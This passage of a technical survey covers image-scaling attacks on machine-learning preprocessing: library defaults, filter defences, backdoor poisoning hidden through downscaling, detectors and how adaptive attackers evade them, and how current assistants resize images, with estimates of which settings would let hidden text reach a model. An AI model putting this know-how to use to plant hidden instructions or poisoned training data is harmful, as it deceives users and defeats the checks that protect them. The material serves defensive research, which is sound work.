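Quiring and colleagues used this analysis to derive the properties of an ideal resizing method. Its kernel should be at least as wide as the step (σ ≥ β), so that it skips no pixels, and should weight all pixels in the window equally. Overlapping windows make the attack even harder. However, reading every pixel takes longer, and equal weights can blur details a classifier needs.

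### Why Pillow and area scaling resist the attack

The team read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0 and found these kernel widths:

| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not available | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

Pillow's kernels widen as the image shrinks more, except for nearest-neighbour. At β = 5, a new pixel depends on up to 10 × 10 = 100 old pixels with bilinear scaling and 20 × 20 = 400 with bicubic scaling. The central pixels still have more weight, but the attacker has to change many pixels.

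Neighbouring windows also overlap, so a change that helps with one new pixel disturbs others. This can make some targets impossible. In the earlier example of Pillow's bilinear weights, where four rows shrink to two, suppose the attacker wants a black row above a light grey row of 200. To make the first new row black, the attacker must blacken the first three old rows. Only the fourth can then brighten the second new row, which reaches at most 3/7 of 255, or 109, instead of 200.

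Pillow's developers adopted the wider kernels to improve image quality. According to the Pillow 2.7.0 release notes, the older bilinear and bicubic methods always used 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 pixels, respectively, and shrank images unsatisfactorily, with results close to nearest-neighbour quality. This similarity to nearest-neighbour also made fixed kernels easy to attack. The new methods can be slower, according to the notes, because they take every source pixel into account.

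The blocks in area scaling don't overlap, but every pixel in a block has equal weight, so the attacker must change the block's average brightness by the full difference between the source and the target. If a 4 × 4 block has brightness 200 and the target is 50, the attacker can lower all 16 pixels by 150 or blacken 12 of them. Either way, the block becomes much darker, and anyone viewing the picture from far enough away to blur each block will see the target image.

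### The defaults in current software

Many developers never choose a downscaling method, so how widely the weakness persists depends on the defaults. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* concluded in October 2020 that only some preprocessing methods on popular machine-learning platforms were vulnerable by default, and this is still the case.

| Library | Default method | Antialiasing by default |
|---|---|---|
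| OpenCV | Bilinear | No; the developer has to select area scaling |
| TensorFlow | Bilinear | No; the developer has to switch it on |
| Pillow | Bicubic | Yes, for most images |
| PyTorch's torchvision | Bilinear | Yes |

OpenCV kept its default in version 5.0, the library's largest update in years according to heise online's *OpenCV 5.0 brings LLMs to the Computer Vision Library*. The OpenCV manual lists no separate antialiasing option for the resize function. TensorFlow has one, which widens the kernel when an image shrinks, but it is off by default. Keras, a neural-network library included in TensorFlow, also leaves antialiasing off by default in its resize function. TensorFlow's area method always antialiases, and its nearest-neighbour method never does.

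Pillow's default resizing method was nearest-neighbour, the easiest to attack, until version 7.0.0 changed it to bicubic in January 2020. Quiring and colleagues studied an earlier version. According to the release notes, *7.0.0 (2020-01-02)*, Pillow still uses nearest-neighbour to shrink images that store colours in a palette and images with only pure black and white pixels. A program that resizes such a file without first converting it to full colour or greyscale therefore doesn't benefit from the new default.

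Torchvision, the image library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, can resize Pillow images or tensors, the arrays of numbers that neural networks process. In bilinear and bicubic mode, it always antialiased Pillow images but did not antialias tensors by default, so the same picture could be safe in one format and vulnerable in the other. According to the library's *Resize* manual page, version 0.17 turned antialiasing on by default for both. Developers can still turn it off for tensors, and antialiasing has no effect on nearest-neighbour scaling.

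*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found the same differences between resizing libraries, which it compared because resizing affects the scores researchers use to judge image generators. It found that Pillow consistently antialiased its results and that programs for computing a common score left TensorFlow's antialiasing option off.

### Tests on 600 images and 36 people

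Quiring and colleagues tested their analysis on 600 source images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They paired each with a random target image of a different class and used VGG19, a classifier that takes 224 × 224-pixel images. There were 120 pairs in each of five bands of scaling ratio: 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–7.5 and 7.5–10.

A successful attack had to mislead the classifier and escape human notice. The team counted the classifier as misled if VGG19's five most likely labels for the downscaled image included any of its five most likely labels for the target image. By this measure, the attack worked against nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in all three libraries. The success rate was notably lower only for Pillow's bilinear method, at 87%, because some image pairs had no solution. Pillow's wider kernels therefore did little to stop an attacker from producing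 the target image.

The team showed 36 participants three attack images from each band and asked whether they could see the source's class, the target's class or an unrelated one. The attack succeeded if a participant chose only the source's class. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most attack images went unnoticed at scaling ratios above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, participants spotted the hidden picture every time.

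This count favors the attacker in one respect, because it includes as fooled any participant who saw odd speckles but could not tell what they showed. But the participants knew they were looking for objects, and someone glancing at a photo before uploading it would probably be less attentive. The hidden pictures were photos of objects, so the study does not establish how visible hidden text would be.

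A numerical measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), showed the same trend:

**PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),**

where MSE is the average squared difference between the source image and the attack image. Higher values mean a closer match. Quiring and colleagues treated anything above 25 decibels (dB) as a strong match, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 14 brightness levels per pixel. They treated anything below 15 dB, or about 45 levels, as a failed attack. At high ratios, attack images for OpenCV and TensorFlow exceeded 25 dB.

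### Attacks designed for Pillow and area scaling

A defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows about it and plans around it. The team changed the optimisation problem to make attacks on Pillow less visible. In each calculation, the program could change two pixels freely, as in the successful attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow, and the rest by at most 10 brightness levels. The team tried this on 120 image pairs for each scaling method, with ratios between 4 and 5. No attack succeeded with bilinear scaling. One (0.83%) succeeded with bicubic scaling, but that image showed obvious traces of the target.

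Attacking area scaling required a new method, because area scaling works on rectangular blocks and the 2019 program works on columns and rows. Quiring and colleagues tried two strategies. One spread small changes over all the pixels in a block until the block's average reached the target. The other changed as few pixels as possible, setting one after another to pure black or white.

Both strategies produced the right target class for every pair, but neither hid the attack. The average PSNR was 8.6 dB when the attack spread the changes and 6.7 dB when it concentrated them, or typical differences of about 95 and 118 brightness levels. The concentrated attack changed around half of the pixels in most images. Even the easiest pairs required changing 28% of the pixels, which left the source image unrecognisable.

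The team then made the attacker's task easier by pairing each target image with the source image whose downscaled version was closest to it and keeping the 100 best pairs. The average PSNR rose to 16 dB and 12 dB, but the target was still visible in every image. Because 16 dB is above the team's own 15 dB threshold for a failed attack, their conclusion that the attack failed depends on their inspection of the images. They did not report showing these images to the 36 participants.

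These experiments support area scaling as a strong defence against attacks that change pixels as little as possible. They do not rule out an image in which fine detail distracts the viewer from the blurred version. In 2025 and 2026, researchers made images whose hidden content still appears after area scaling.

### Repairing the pixels before downscaling

Area scaling and Pillow's wider kernels leave a faint trace of the attack, because the altered pixels still contribute to the average. Suppose an attacker prepares an image for nearest-neighbour scaling at β = 5 and turns one pixel in each block of 25 from white to black. Area scaling then darkens the block by 255/25, or about 10 brightness levels. This was too little for VGG19 to recognise the target, but the noise sometimes kept it from recognising the source. The study did not test whether a model that reads text could make out lettering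 this faint.

Quiring and colleagues therefore designed two filters that repair the image before downscaling. Both rely on the defender knowing exactly which pixels the downscaling method will read. For each of these pixels, the selective median filter takes the surrounding 2β × 2β window and excludes the other pixels that the method will read, since the attacker may have changed those too. It then replaces the pixel with the median of the rest. If the attacker has put a black pixel in a light grey area, the filter turns it back to light grey. To control the result, the attacker typically has to change about half of the window.

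The selective random filter works like the selective median filter but copies a randomly chosen pixel from the window, which is faster. The median filter's running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio β, so doubling β for the same output size makes it take about four times as long, while the random filter's running time does not depend on β. However, the random filter loses some image quality, and its result varies from one run to the next.

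Both filters blocked every attack image that had worked against the unprotected methods. The median filter also interfered very little with the classifier:

| | Median filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack images for which VGG19 gave the source image's label again | 99.6–100% | 88.1–97.7% |
| Ordinary images for which the label stayed correct | 98.9–99.6% | 89.1–98.0% |

The ranges cover the different libraries and methods. The random filter did worst with nearest-neighbour scaling. In a timing test on 2,000 images, both filters were much slower than plain nearest-neighbour scaling but almost ten times faster than running VGG19, so they would add little to the total time.

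An adaptive attacker can also change the surrounding pixels so that the filter restores the altered value. Against the median filter, the attack raises or lowers pixels in the window until the median equals the value the attacker wants. This started to work only when the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window. The random filter required more changes and has no sharp threshold, because if 60% of a window has the attacker's value, the filter picks that value about 60% of the time. Changing 20% of the pixels already left clear traces in the picture, and people shown the attack on the median filter noticed it in the vast majority of cases.

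### How far the protection reaches

The evidence supports the claim that the new defence's filters stop attacks that try to turn one realistic photo into an unrelated one without visibly changing the original. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that the defence "prevents all possible attack variants".

In an appendix, Quiring and colleagues prove that their attack on the median filter makes the fewest changes possible when the filter's windows do not overlap. The actual defence uses overlapping windows by design, so the proof does not cover it. Overlap could help the attacker, since one changed pixel may affect several medians.

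The number of pixels an attacker must change also depends on the picture. In a window of five pixels with brightness 190, 195, 200, 205 and 210, an attacker who wants a median of 255 has to change three. If the values are 0, 0, 0, 255 and 255, as might happen at the edge of a black stripe, changing one is enough. For this reason, Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give a general bound. They tested selected source images against area scaling but did not report such a test for the filters, so the filters might be less effective on a source image full of sharp black and white detail. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, with Quiring as lead author, later called the defences "provably effective", which overstates the 2020 proof.

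The filters can also fail when the attacker does not need a complete hidden picture. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) confirmed that existing defences block the ordinary attack, then used the downscaling step to hide adversarial noise that misleads the classifier. With the median filter in place, this still worked better than attacking the classifier alone. Of the five defences they tested, only the random filter removed that advantage. The conditions under which Quiring and colleagues had tested the median filter no longer applied, because the downscaled image did not have to look like anything in particular.

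Another assumption is that the defender sees the attacker's pixels directly. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) put the attack in raw camera-sensor data, which the camera's software converts into an ordinary image before it is shrunk. It found that median and random filtering were not necessarily reliable there, because a defence has to undo the attacker's changes without damaging the rest of the picture.

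Trail of Bits advised in 2025 against relying on the least vulnerable downscaling method, since attacks also work on methods other than nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. Quiring and colleagues had recommended area scaling wherever its blurring does no harm. The two positions are compatible. Area scaling is a sensible default because switching to it from a fixed kernel is easy and defeats the attacks that need only a few pixels, but a system that can send email or read private files also needs other protection.

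Area scaling and the filters also do not alert the operator to an attempted attack. This matters most for people who collect training images from the internet or publish image collections, because the altered files remain in the collection and software may later shrink them with a vulnerable method.

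## Poisoned training data, detection and combined attacks, 2020 to 2023

Developers often train classifiers on images that other people made, so anyone who can add or alter some of those images can influence what the classifiers learn. Researchers call this data poisoning. A person looking through the images can often see the changes, which is the main drawback for the attacker. In 2020, Quiring and Rieck used image-scaling attacks to hide the changes in the full-size images, so that the changes appeared only in the small copies used for training.

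### Hiding a backdoor

A classifier with a backdoor works normally unless an image contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which makes it give an answer the attacker has chosen. Quiring and Rieck built theirs with BadNets, a simple method from 2017. The attacker stamps a black square in the lower left corner of some training images and changes their labels to, say, "cat", so the classifier learns to associate the square with cats.

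To hide the square, the attacker uses the unmarked picture as the source image and a small copy with the square added as the target image. When the attacker does this depends on what they control. A contractor who trains the whole model for a client can leave the square visible in the training images, but would want to hide it in pictures submitted later. An insider who can alter only the training images would hide it there. The trigger can then appear openly in the physical world, for instance on a road sign, without a scaling attack.

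The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel photos in ten classes. Quiring and Rieck enlarged the photos to 256 × 256 pixels so that they could be scaled down again (β = 8). With 5% of the training data altered, or about 2,000 of 40,000 images, the trigger produced the chosen answer almost every time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. Hiding the square did not lower the success rate in either scenario.

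This was an easy case for the attacker because, at a whole-number ratio, the TensorFlow version Quiring and Rieck used read only one pixel in 64. They also judged visibility themselves instead of testing it on other people. They saw unusual noise where the square was hidden, but thought that someone checking the images quickly would probably miss it.

Hiding the square also does nothing about the false label, and an auditor may still notice a dog labelled "cat". The second attack they tested, clean-label poisoning, avoids this problem. The attacker picks one particular picture Z, such as a photo of a dog, that the finished classifier should mistake for a cat. They then blend a faint copy of Z into several correctly labelled cat pictures X:

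**X′ = α · Z + (1 − α) · X**

With α = 0.3, a pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 50 in the dog picture becomes 155. The faint dog is normally noticeable, but a scaling attack can hide it by using X as the source image and a small copy of X′ as the target image. In tests on 50 pairs of classes, hiding the dog lowered the success rate only slightly, and Quiring and Rieck could not see the dog even on close inspection. The attacker can later submit the dog picture unaltered.

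Kim and colleagues described a way to hide a backdoor without false labels, using face recognition as an example. The attacker takes photos of various people wearing black-framed glasses and hides each one in a photo of the system's administrator. Whoever assembles the training data sees the administrator's face with the administrator's name. But the classifier is trained on the hidden photos, all under that name, and may later accept anyone wearing such glasses as the administrator.

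### Three ways to spot an attack image

The two checks from 2019, brightness histograms and colour scattering, failed to find the hidden black squares. Kim and colleagues proposed three other checks in a system called Decamouflage.

The first makes the same round trip as the histogram check, shrinking the image and enlarging it again, but compares the result with the original directly. The measure is either the mean squared error (MSE) of their pixels or the structural similarity index (SSIM):

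**SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + c₁)(2σ_AB + c₂) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + c₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂))**

Here μ is a picture's average brightness, σ² is its variance, and σ_AB is the covariance of the two pictures. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the denominator away from zero. Identical pictures score 1.

The second check applies a minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the darkest one in its neighbourhood, such as a 2 × 2 block. If an attacker has scattered dark pixels over a light area, the filter enlarges them until the target image appears. An ordinary photo changes much less. The software again measures this change with MSE or SSIM.

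The third check comes from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in files. A Fourier transform turns the picture into a spectrum, a map of how strongly each wave contributes to the picture, with the longest waves in the centre. Most ordinary photos produce one bright spot there. An attacker's regularly spaced pixels add more spots, so the check flags any image with two or more. Among 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 attack images, 99.3% of the ordinary ones had a single spot and 98.2% of the attack images had several.

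Kim and colleagues set their thresholds on one image collection and tested them on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 attack images made from another. A majority vote of the three checks was right 99.9% of the time when the defender had example attack images for choosing the thresholds, and 99.8% when the defender had only ordinary images. Each check took between 3 and 174 milliseconds per image on a desktop computer. The few attack images that went undetected were mostly poor ones, and commercial recognition services usually failed to recognise the target in them.

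All the test images came from the program that Xiao and colleagues had released, and each attack replaced the whole picture, so the 99.8% figure does not show that Decamouflage can catch unfamiliar attacks. The vote added little accuracy, since the first check alone had reached 99.9% with MSE. Kim and colleagues expected the vote to make evasion harder, because an attacker would have to get past several checks at once, but they did not test that.

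### The 2023 retest

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, by Quiring, Müller and Rieck, retested these checks on larger and more varied ImageNet photos. It used 585 attack images for each of seven vulnerable combinations of library and downscaling method, and 585 ordinary images. It used half of the images to set each threshold so that about 1% of ordinary images would cause a false alarm, and tested the checks on the other half.

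Decamouflage's round trip still worked well with MSE, at 98.54% accuracy, but reached only 76.21% with SSIM. The minimum filter reached 85.15% at best. Counting bright spots was right exactly half the time and never raised a false alarm, so it must have missed every attack. According to the study, ordinary photos can also have several spots, such as when they show a car's radiator grille, but this would explain false alarms better than missed attacks.

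The retest also found a probable programming error. Kim and colleagues had recommended MSE and rejected the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) because its values for ordinary and attack images overlapped. But PSNR is calculated from MSE alone, so the two should separate the images equally well, and in the retest they did. According to the 2023 study, the cause may have been an integer overflow in the earlier code, in which a number too large for its storage space is stored as a different number.

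### Searching the spectrum and the pixels

The 2023 study sorts detection methods into two groups. Frequency methods search the spectrum, and spatial methods examine the pixels. Its main improvement to the frequency methods was to work out where the bright spots should be instead of counting all of them. The defender knows the size to which the image will shrink, and therefore how far apart the attacker's pixels must be. If the smaller image has m′ rows and n′ columns, and the centre of the spectrum is at (c_m, c_n), the spots appear at

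**(c_m + k₁ · m′, c_n + k₂ · n′),**

where k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers between −β/2 and β/2. Suppose an image of 1120 × 1120 pixels shrinks to 224 × 224. The attacker's changes repeat every five pixels, or 224 times across the picture. This puts spots 224 and 448 steps from the centre in each direction, which makes 24 in total besides the central one. A radiator grille may also produce spots, but they will rarely fall on these positions.

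The study turned this into two measures. "Peak distance" divides the spectrum into sections, one for each expected spot, and measures how far the brightest point in each section is from the expected position. "Peak spectrum" ranks the brightness around the expected positions against the rest of the spectrum.

Among the spatial methods, the "clean filter" repairs the image with the selective median filter from 2020 and compares the result with the unrepaired version. A large difference suggests that someone altered the pixels that the downscaling method reads. To detect small alterations, the "patch-clean filter" shrinks both versions, cuts them into patches and calculates a PSNR for each pair of patches. It reports an attack if the lowest PSNR is far below the average. A "targeted" variant works at full size and compares only the pixels that the downscaling method reads.

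| Method | Accuracy when the attack replaces the whole picture | Accuracy when the attack adds a small black square |
|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Clean filter (median, SSIM) | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Round trip (MSE or PSNR) | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Targeted patch-clean filter | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Patch-clean filter | 50.0% | 75.7% |

A majority vote of four detection methods found every attack that replaced the whole picture, with no false alarms. The two frequency measures also stayed above 99% when the attack only blended in a target image at 30% strength.

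### Why small changes are harder to catch

The black square covered 225 of the 50,176 pixels in the model input, or 0.45%. A method that compares whole pictures averages the change over all the pixels. Changing only those 225 by 200 brightness levels each raises the mean squared error by about 180, compared with 40,000 if every pixel changed that much. An increase of 180 is hard to distinguish from the differences that shrinking and enlarging cause in any detailed photo.

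Comparing patches avoids much of this averaging. The frequency methods also still work, because even a small group of regularly spaced pixels produces spots in the predicted places, although fainter ones. Peak spectrum detected a black circle of 305 pixels with 93.0% accuracy. With a smaller circle, the results were similar to those for the square. A rainbow-coloured box was harder to detect, at 78.8%, because its mixed colours produced weaker spots, according to the study.

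The best vote for small changes caught 86% of the attacks, with 2% false alarms. This may be good enough for screening a training collection, where a person can examine the flagged files. A service that receives a million ordinary photos a day would get about 20,000 false alarms.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The frequency methods were the most accurate against ordinary attacks but the easiest to evade. To evade peak spectrum, the 2023 study weakened the waves at the positions the detector examines. To evade peak distance, it added bright spots elsewhere, so that the brightest point in each section was no longer in the expected place.

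For attacks on the whole picture, reducing the telltale waves to 20% of their strength lowered peak spectrum's accuracy from 99.9% to 63.1%, but it also lowered the attack success rate to 83.7% and reduced the images' brightness and contrast. For the small square, the same reduction lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 48.5% and left the success rate unchanged at about 77%. Even a mild version of the added spots cut peak distance's accuracy for the small square to 33.0%, so the detector probably missed nearly every attack. The results are consistent with a test set that had two attack images for each ordinary one, in which a detector that flagged no images would be right a third of the time.

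The study concludes that the spatial methods withstand adaptive attackers, but it did not test this experimentally. It argues that enlarging an image uses every pixel, often several times, so an attacker cannot hide changes from the round trip, and that the clean filter inherits the strengths of the 2020 median filter. These arguments are persuasive for attacks on the whole picture, but much less so for small changes, where the only spatial methods that work rely on patches. The study acknowledges that an attacker might spread a trigger over several patches and leaves that question open. It recommends combining both kinds of detection with prevention.

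### What this implies for hidden text

None of these studies tried to detect hidden writing, so what follows is inferred from their results. Suppose a model input measures 1000 × 1000 pixels and contains one hidden line of 40 characters, each in a space of 10 × 20 pixels. The line occupies 8,000 pixels, or 0.8% of the picture, and the letter strokes fill only part of that space, so it is closer in size to the square and the circle than to a hidden wolf. Like the histogram, the other methods that compare whole pictures would probably miss it, including the round trip that worked so well for Decamouflage.

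The patch-based and frequency methods would have a better chance, though lettering mixes light and dark and might produce weak spots, as the rainbow box did. An attacker who suppressed those spots might also make the sentence illegible, whereas a classifier can still learn to respond to a slightly distorted square. Only tests with real lettering can settle which effect matters more, and the classifier results do not show that a detector can protect an assistant.

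### Attacking the scaler and the classifier together

All these detectors depend on the downscaled image being clearly different from the full-size picture. In the attack that Gao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022, the downscaled image still looks like the source image but contains adversarial noise.

They assumed the attacker can submit pictures and see only the resulting label. Existing attacks in this situation try many slightly different pictures to find the boundary where the label changes, then move along it towards a picture that closely resembles the original. At each step, they add random noise to work out which direction to move. On a large image, most of this noise lands on pixels that the downscaling method barely uses, so those queries reveal little.

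The new technique generates the noise at the model's input size and then projects it back onto the large image. An exact projection would require solving a complete image-scaling attack for every noise sample. Gao and colleagues found that a single gradient calculation worked almost as well, since the noise is random. For plain downscaling, this calculation adds noise only to the pixels the scaler uses, in proportion to their weights.

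They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures of 672 × 672 pixels, which OpenCV's bilinear method shrank to 224 × 224 for the classifier ResNet-50. An attack succeeded if it changed the label while keeping the total change ‖Δ‖₂, divided by β, within 1.0, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Dividing by β allows a fair comparison between images of different sizes. With HopSkipJump, one of the two existing attacks they adapted, the success rates were:

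| What the attacker exploits | 10,000 queries | 15,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier alone | 33.0% | 45.0% | 53.0% |
| Downscaling and the classifier | 74.0% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| The same, with the 2020 median filter in place | 39.2% | 57.7% | 67.0% |

With no defence in place, the combined attack did better with 10,000 queries than the ordinary one with 20,000. In a second test, on photos of faces, the typical change needed fell by a factor of about 3 at β = 3 and about 5 at β = 5. This is expected from the earlier analysis of pixel weights, because at these ratios OpenCV's bilinear method uses only one pixel in β².

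The median filter had stopped hidden pictures because the attacker had to change about half the pixels in each window. Adversarial noise requires only small shifts in brightness. In a window with brightness values 190, 195, 200, 205 and 210, changing one pixel by five levels raises the median from 200 to 205. The filter still hindered these attacks at first, because changing a single pixel further soon stops affecting the median. Gao and colleagues solved this by treating the median as a kind of weighted average when they calculated which way to shift the pixels. Without that adjustment, only 34% of attacks succeeded after 20,000 queries.

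The random filter withstood the combined attack because, averaged over its random choices, it weights the pixels in a window equally, much like area scaling. Gao and colleagues could not bypass it even with full access to the classifier.

All three Decamouflage checks failed to detect the attack. The changes were so small that attack images and ordinary images had similar MSE and SSIM scores after the round trip. The minimum filter did not separate them either, and the changes added no telltale spots to the spectrum. Gao and colleagues did not rule out that a detector trained on examples might do better. The 2023 study excluded their attack because it depends on the particular classifier, so the study's high detection rates do not apply to it.

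The technique also worked on Tencent's commercial image-recognition service. Gao and colleagues tested 100 pictures with up to 3,000 queries each, which cost $1.18 per picture. Under a looser limit of 2.0 on the total change to a picture, exploiting downscaling raised the success rate from 21.8% to 51.7%. With 1,000 queries it reached 25.9%, more than the ordinary attack achieved with 3,000. They do not expect the same benefit when the limit is on the largest change to any single pixel, because downscaling lets an attacker alter fewer pixels but does not make each alteration smaller.

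### Noise that stays dormant until preprocessing

*CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2026) continues this line of work with an attack that adds a second set of changes to an adversarial image to camouflage the first. Without this camouflage, an adversarial image's features inside a classifier are usually unusual enough for a detector to notice. Before preprocessing, the camouflaged picture looks ordinary to people, gets the correct label and has normal features. Scaling or JPEG compression then upsets the balance between the two sets of changes, making the picture adversarial.

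JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, which changes pixel values slightly. In the 2023 detection study, compressing attack images made small hidden changes somewhat harder to detect. In the new attack, compression alone can be the trigger, so a picture could become harmful without being resized. A service that runs its safety check on the uploaded file would then approve a different picture from the one the classifier receives. To catch such an attack, the service would have to check the model input after all resizing and compression.

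## How assistants resize images and what their users see, 2023 to 2026

Unlike older classifiers, most vision-language models do not need images of one fixed size, but many services still shrink large photos to save money and time. How much a photo shrinks now depends on the provider, the model, the developer's settings and the app, and users rarely see any of these choices.

### From a fixed size to a budget

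Gemma 3, a model that Google released in 2025 for anyone to download, still resized images to a fixed size, as the old classifiers did. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the model's image encoder takes only squares of 896 × 896 pixels. Resizing a 4000 × 3000 photo to that square gives β = 4.5 across and 3.3 down. Google's developers found that the fixed size could make text unreadable and small objects disappear, so they added an optional step called Pan & Scan, which cuts a picture into equal pieces and resizes each to 896 × 896.

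Gemma 4 no longer requires square images. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that accept images of different proportions within a token limit, which ranges from 70 to 1,120 depending on the setting. The large commercial services also set a similar limit, and most shrink images that exceed it.

Companies that host other developers' models set their own image-size limits. Cerebras lists a maximum of 1,344 × 1,344 pixels for the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on its dedicated service, so a 4,000-pixel-wide photo would shrink by a factor of about 3. Cerebras also says that customers' configurations can differ. An attack image made for one copy of a model may therefore fail on another.

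Apps may also need to shrink pictures before sending them because of other limits. If a request to Claude contains more than 20 images, Anthropic advises developers to keep each side of an image within 3,000 pixels. Pictures from earlier in the conversation count towards the 20, so a photo that an app could send at full size in a new chat may need shrinking in a long one.

### The published limits in late 2026

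The table applies the current resizing rules to a 4000 × 3000 pixel photo, a common size for phone cameras. The rules come from OpenAI, from Anthropic and from Google's *Media resolution*. Google publishes no pixel sizes, so the Gemini figures are estimates from *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026).

| Model and setting | Published limit | Size after downscaling | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | Full size, but rejected above 30,000 patches | 4000 × 3000 | 1 |
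| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 2,500 patches | 1824 × 1368 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 512 pixels | 512 × 384 | 7.8 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | Long side of 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens | 2212 × 1659 | 1.8 |
| Earlier Claude models | Long side of 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens | 1270 × 952 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default or "high" | 1,120 tokens | About 2,300 pixels wide | About 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, "low" | 280 tokens | About 1,300 pixels wide | About 3.1 |
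| Gemini 3 and 4, "ultra high" | 2,240 tokens | About 3,400 pixels wide | About 1.2 |

For Claude, the token limit usually matters more than the limit on the long side. In Anthropic's example, a scanned A4 page is 1075 × 1520 pixels. Both sides are under 1,568 pixels, but the page needs 2,145 tokens, so an earlier Claude model receives it at 924 × 1307. A developer who checked only the long side would wrongly conclude that the page is not downscaled.

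To estimate how much Gemini shrinks images, Vohra and Xu placed random five-character codes in ten text sizes on plain grey images and recorded the smallest size that each model read correctly half the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash needed capitals 4.2 pixels tall on an image 1,024 pixels wide, and 7.5 pixels tall on one 4,096 pixels wide at a setting equivalent to the default. If downscaling explains the whole difference, the service had shrunk the larger image by a factor of about 1.8 (7.5 / 4.2), to roughly 2,300 pixels wide. The estimate assumes that the service does not shrink the smaller image at Gemini's highest setting. Vohra and Xu warn that the estimated widths may be too large, in which case the true ratios are higher. They tested two Gemini 3 models but not Gemini 4, for which Google lists the same token limits.

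The same test supports Anthropic's published rule. On the largest images, Vohra and Xu compared Claude's current limit with the older one, which they applied themselves. The rule predicts that text must be 1.74 times as tall under the older limit to be equally readable. They measured ratios of 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but only about 1.55 for both models on the next-largest images.

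### What the ratios mean for an attacker

Most current default settings make it hard to hide anything in a 12-megapixel photo. At a scaling ratio of β = 1.8, even nearest-neighbour scaling uses about 31% of the original pixels, and bilinear scaling may use all of them. In the 2020 tests, most attack images went unnoticed only at ratios above 5. Those images hid whole photos. A short line of text would alter less of the picture, but the altered area would probably still look odd.

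Earlier models shrink photos more by default. Under OpenAI's published rules, the default ratio for the same photo is 3.9 with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, 2.2 with GPT-5.4, 1.1 with GPT-5.5 and 1 with GPT-6 Astra. For Claude, the ratio fell from 3.1 to 1.8 with version 4.7. The companies present the larger sizes as a way to read fine detail, but larger sizes also make image-scaling attacks harder to hide.

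An attacker can partly offset lower downscaling ratios by using a larger file. An 8000 × 6000 pixel photo, which is within Claude's limit of 8,000 pixels a side, has a ratio of 3.6 with current Claude models and 6.3 with earlier ones. Vohra and Xu's estimates imply a ratio of about 3.1 for Gemini's default setting. OpenAI's default setting rejects the photo because the image would need 47,000 patches.

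The settings that shrink images most help the attacker most. GPT-6 Astra's "low" setting shrinks a 4,000-pixel-wide photo by a factor of 7.8, to 512 × 384, and nearest-neighbour scaling would read only 1.6% of the original pixels. The smaller picture still has room for a sentence. In Vohra and Xu's test, when images were small enough not to be shrunk, every model could read half the codes at a capital-letter height of 6 pixels or less. Those codes were black on white, so hidden text with less contrast would probably have to be larger.

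Rejecting large pictures also moves some of the downscaling into developers' own programs. Vohra and Xu asked models 601 questions about small details in large photos, and OpenAI's default setting rejected the photo for 215 of them. A developer whose users upload such photos has to cut them up or shrink them first, perhaps with OpenCV's default bilinear method, which has no antialiasing. A ratio of 1 in OpenAI's table therefore does not mean that an app built on GPT-6 Astra is safe.

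### Sizes without a kernel

An attacker needs to know the downscaling method (the kernel) as well as the size of the downscaled picture. OpenAI and Anthropic publish enough to calculate the size, and Anthropic also supplies code for the calculation. Neither company names the downscaling method its servers use in its guide. Anthropic's code includes an example for developers who want to resize pictures themselves with Pillow, but Anthropic's servers may not resize pictures the same way.

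Google does not publish the size to which Gemini's images are resized or the method used. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), a study of how models read tables in documents, notes that Gemini's architecture is also undisclosed. The Gemma 4 report includes a resizing algorithm, but a hosted copy may not follow it. A developer asked on Google's developer forum, in *Preprocessing of hosted `gemma-4-26b-a4b-it`*, whether the hosted model processes images the same way as the downloadable one, and which interpolation, padding and tiling it uses.

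The 2019 tests on commercial services showed that an attacker can often discover unpublished settings by sending test images. Users and developers who want to reproduce the model input usually have less reason to run such tests, so the lack of published settings may hinder them more.

### Cutting pictures into tiles

Some services cut a large picture into tiles, and the order of cutting and shrinking affects the attack. For GPT-4o and other models with tile-based pricing, OpenAI shrinks the whole picture first. The 4000 × 3000 photo becomes 1024 × 768, and OpenAI then counts the four 512-pixel squares needed to cover it. Cutting does not change which original pixels the downscaling method uses, so the attacker can treat the photo as one picture.

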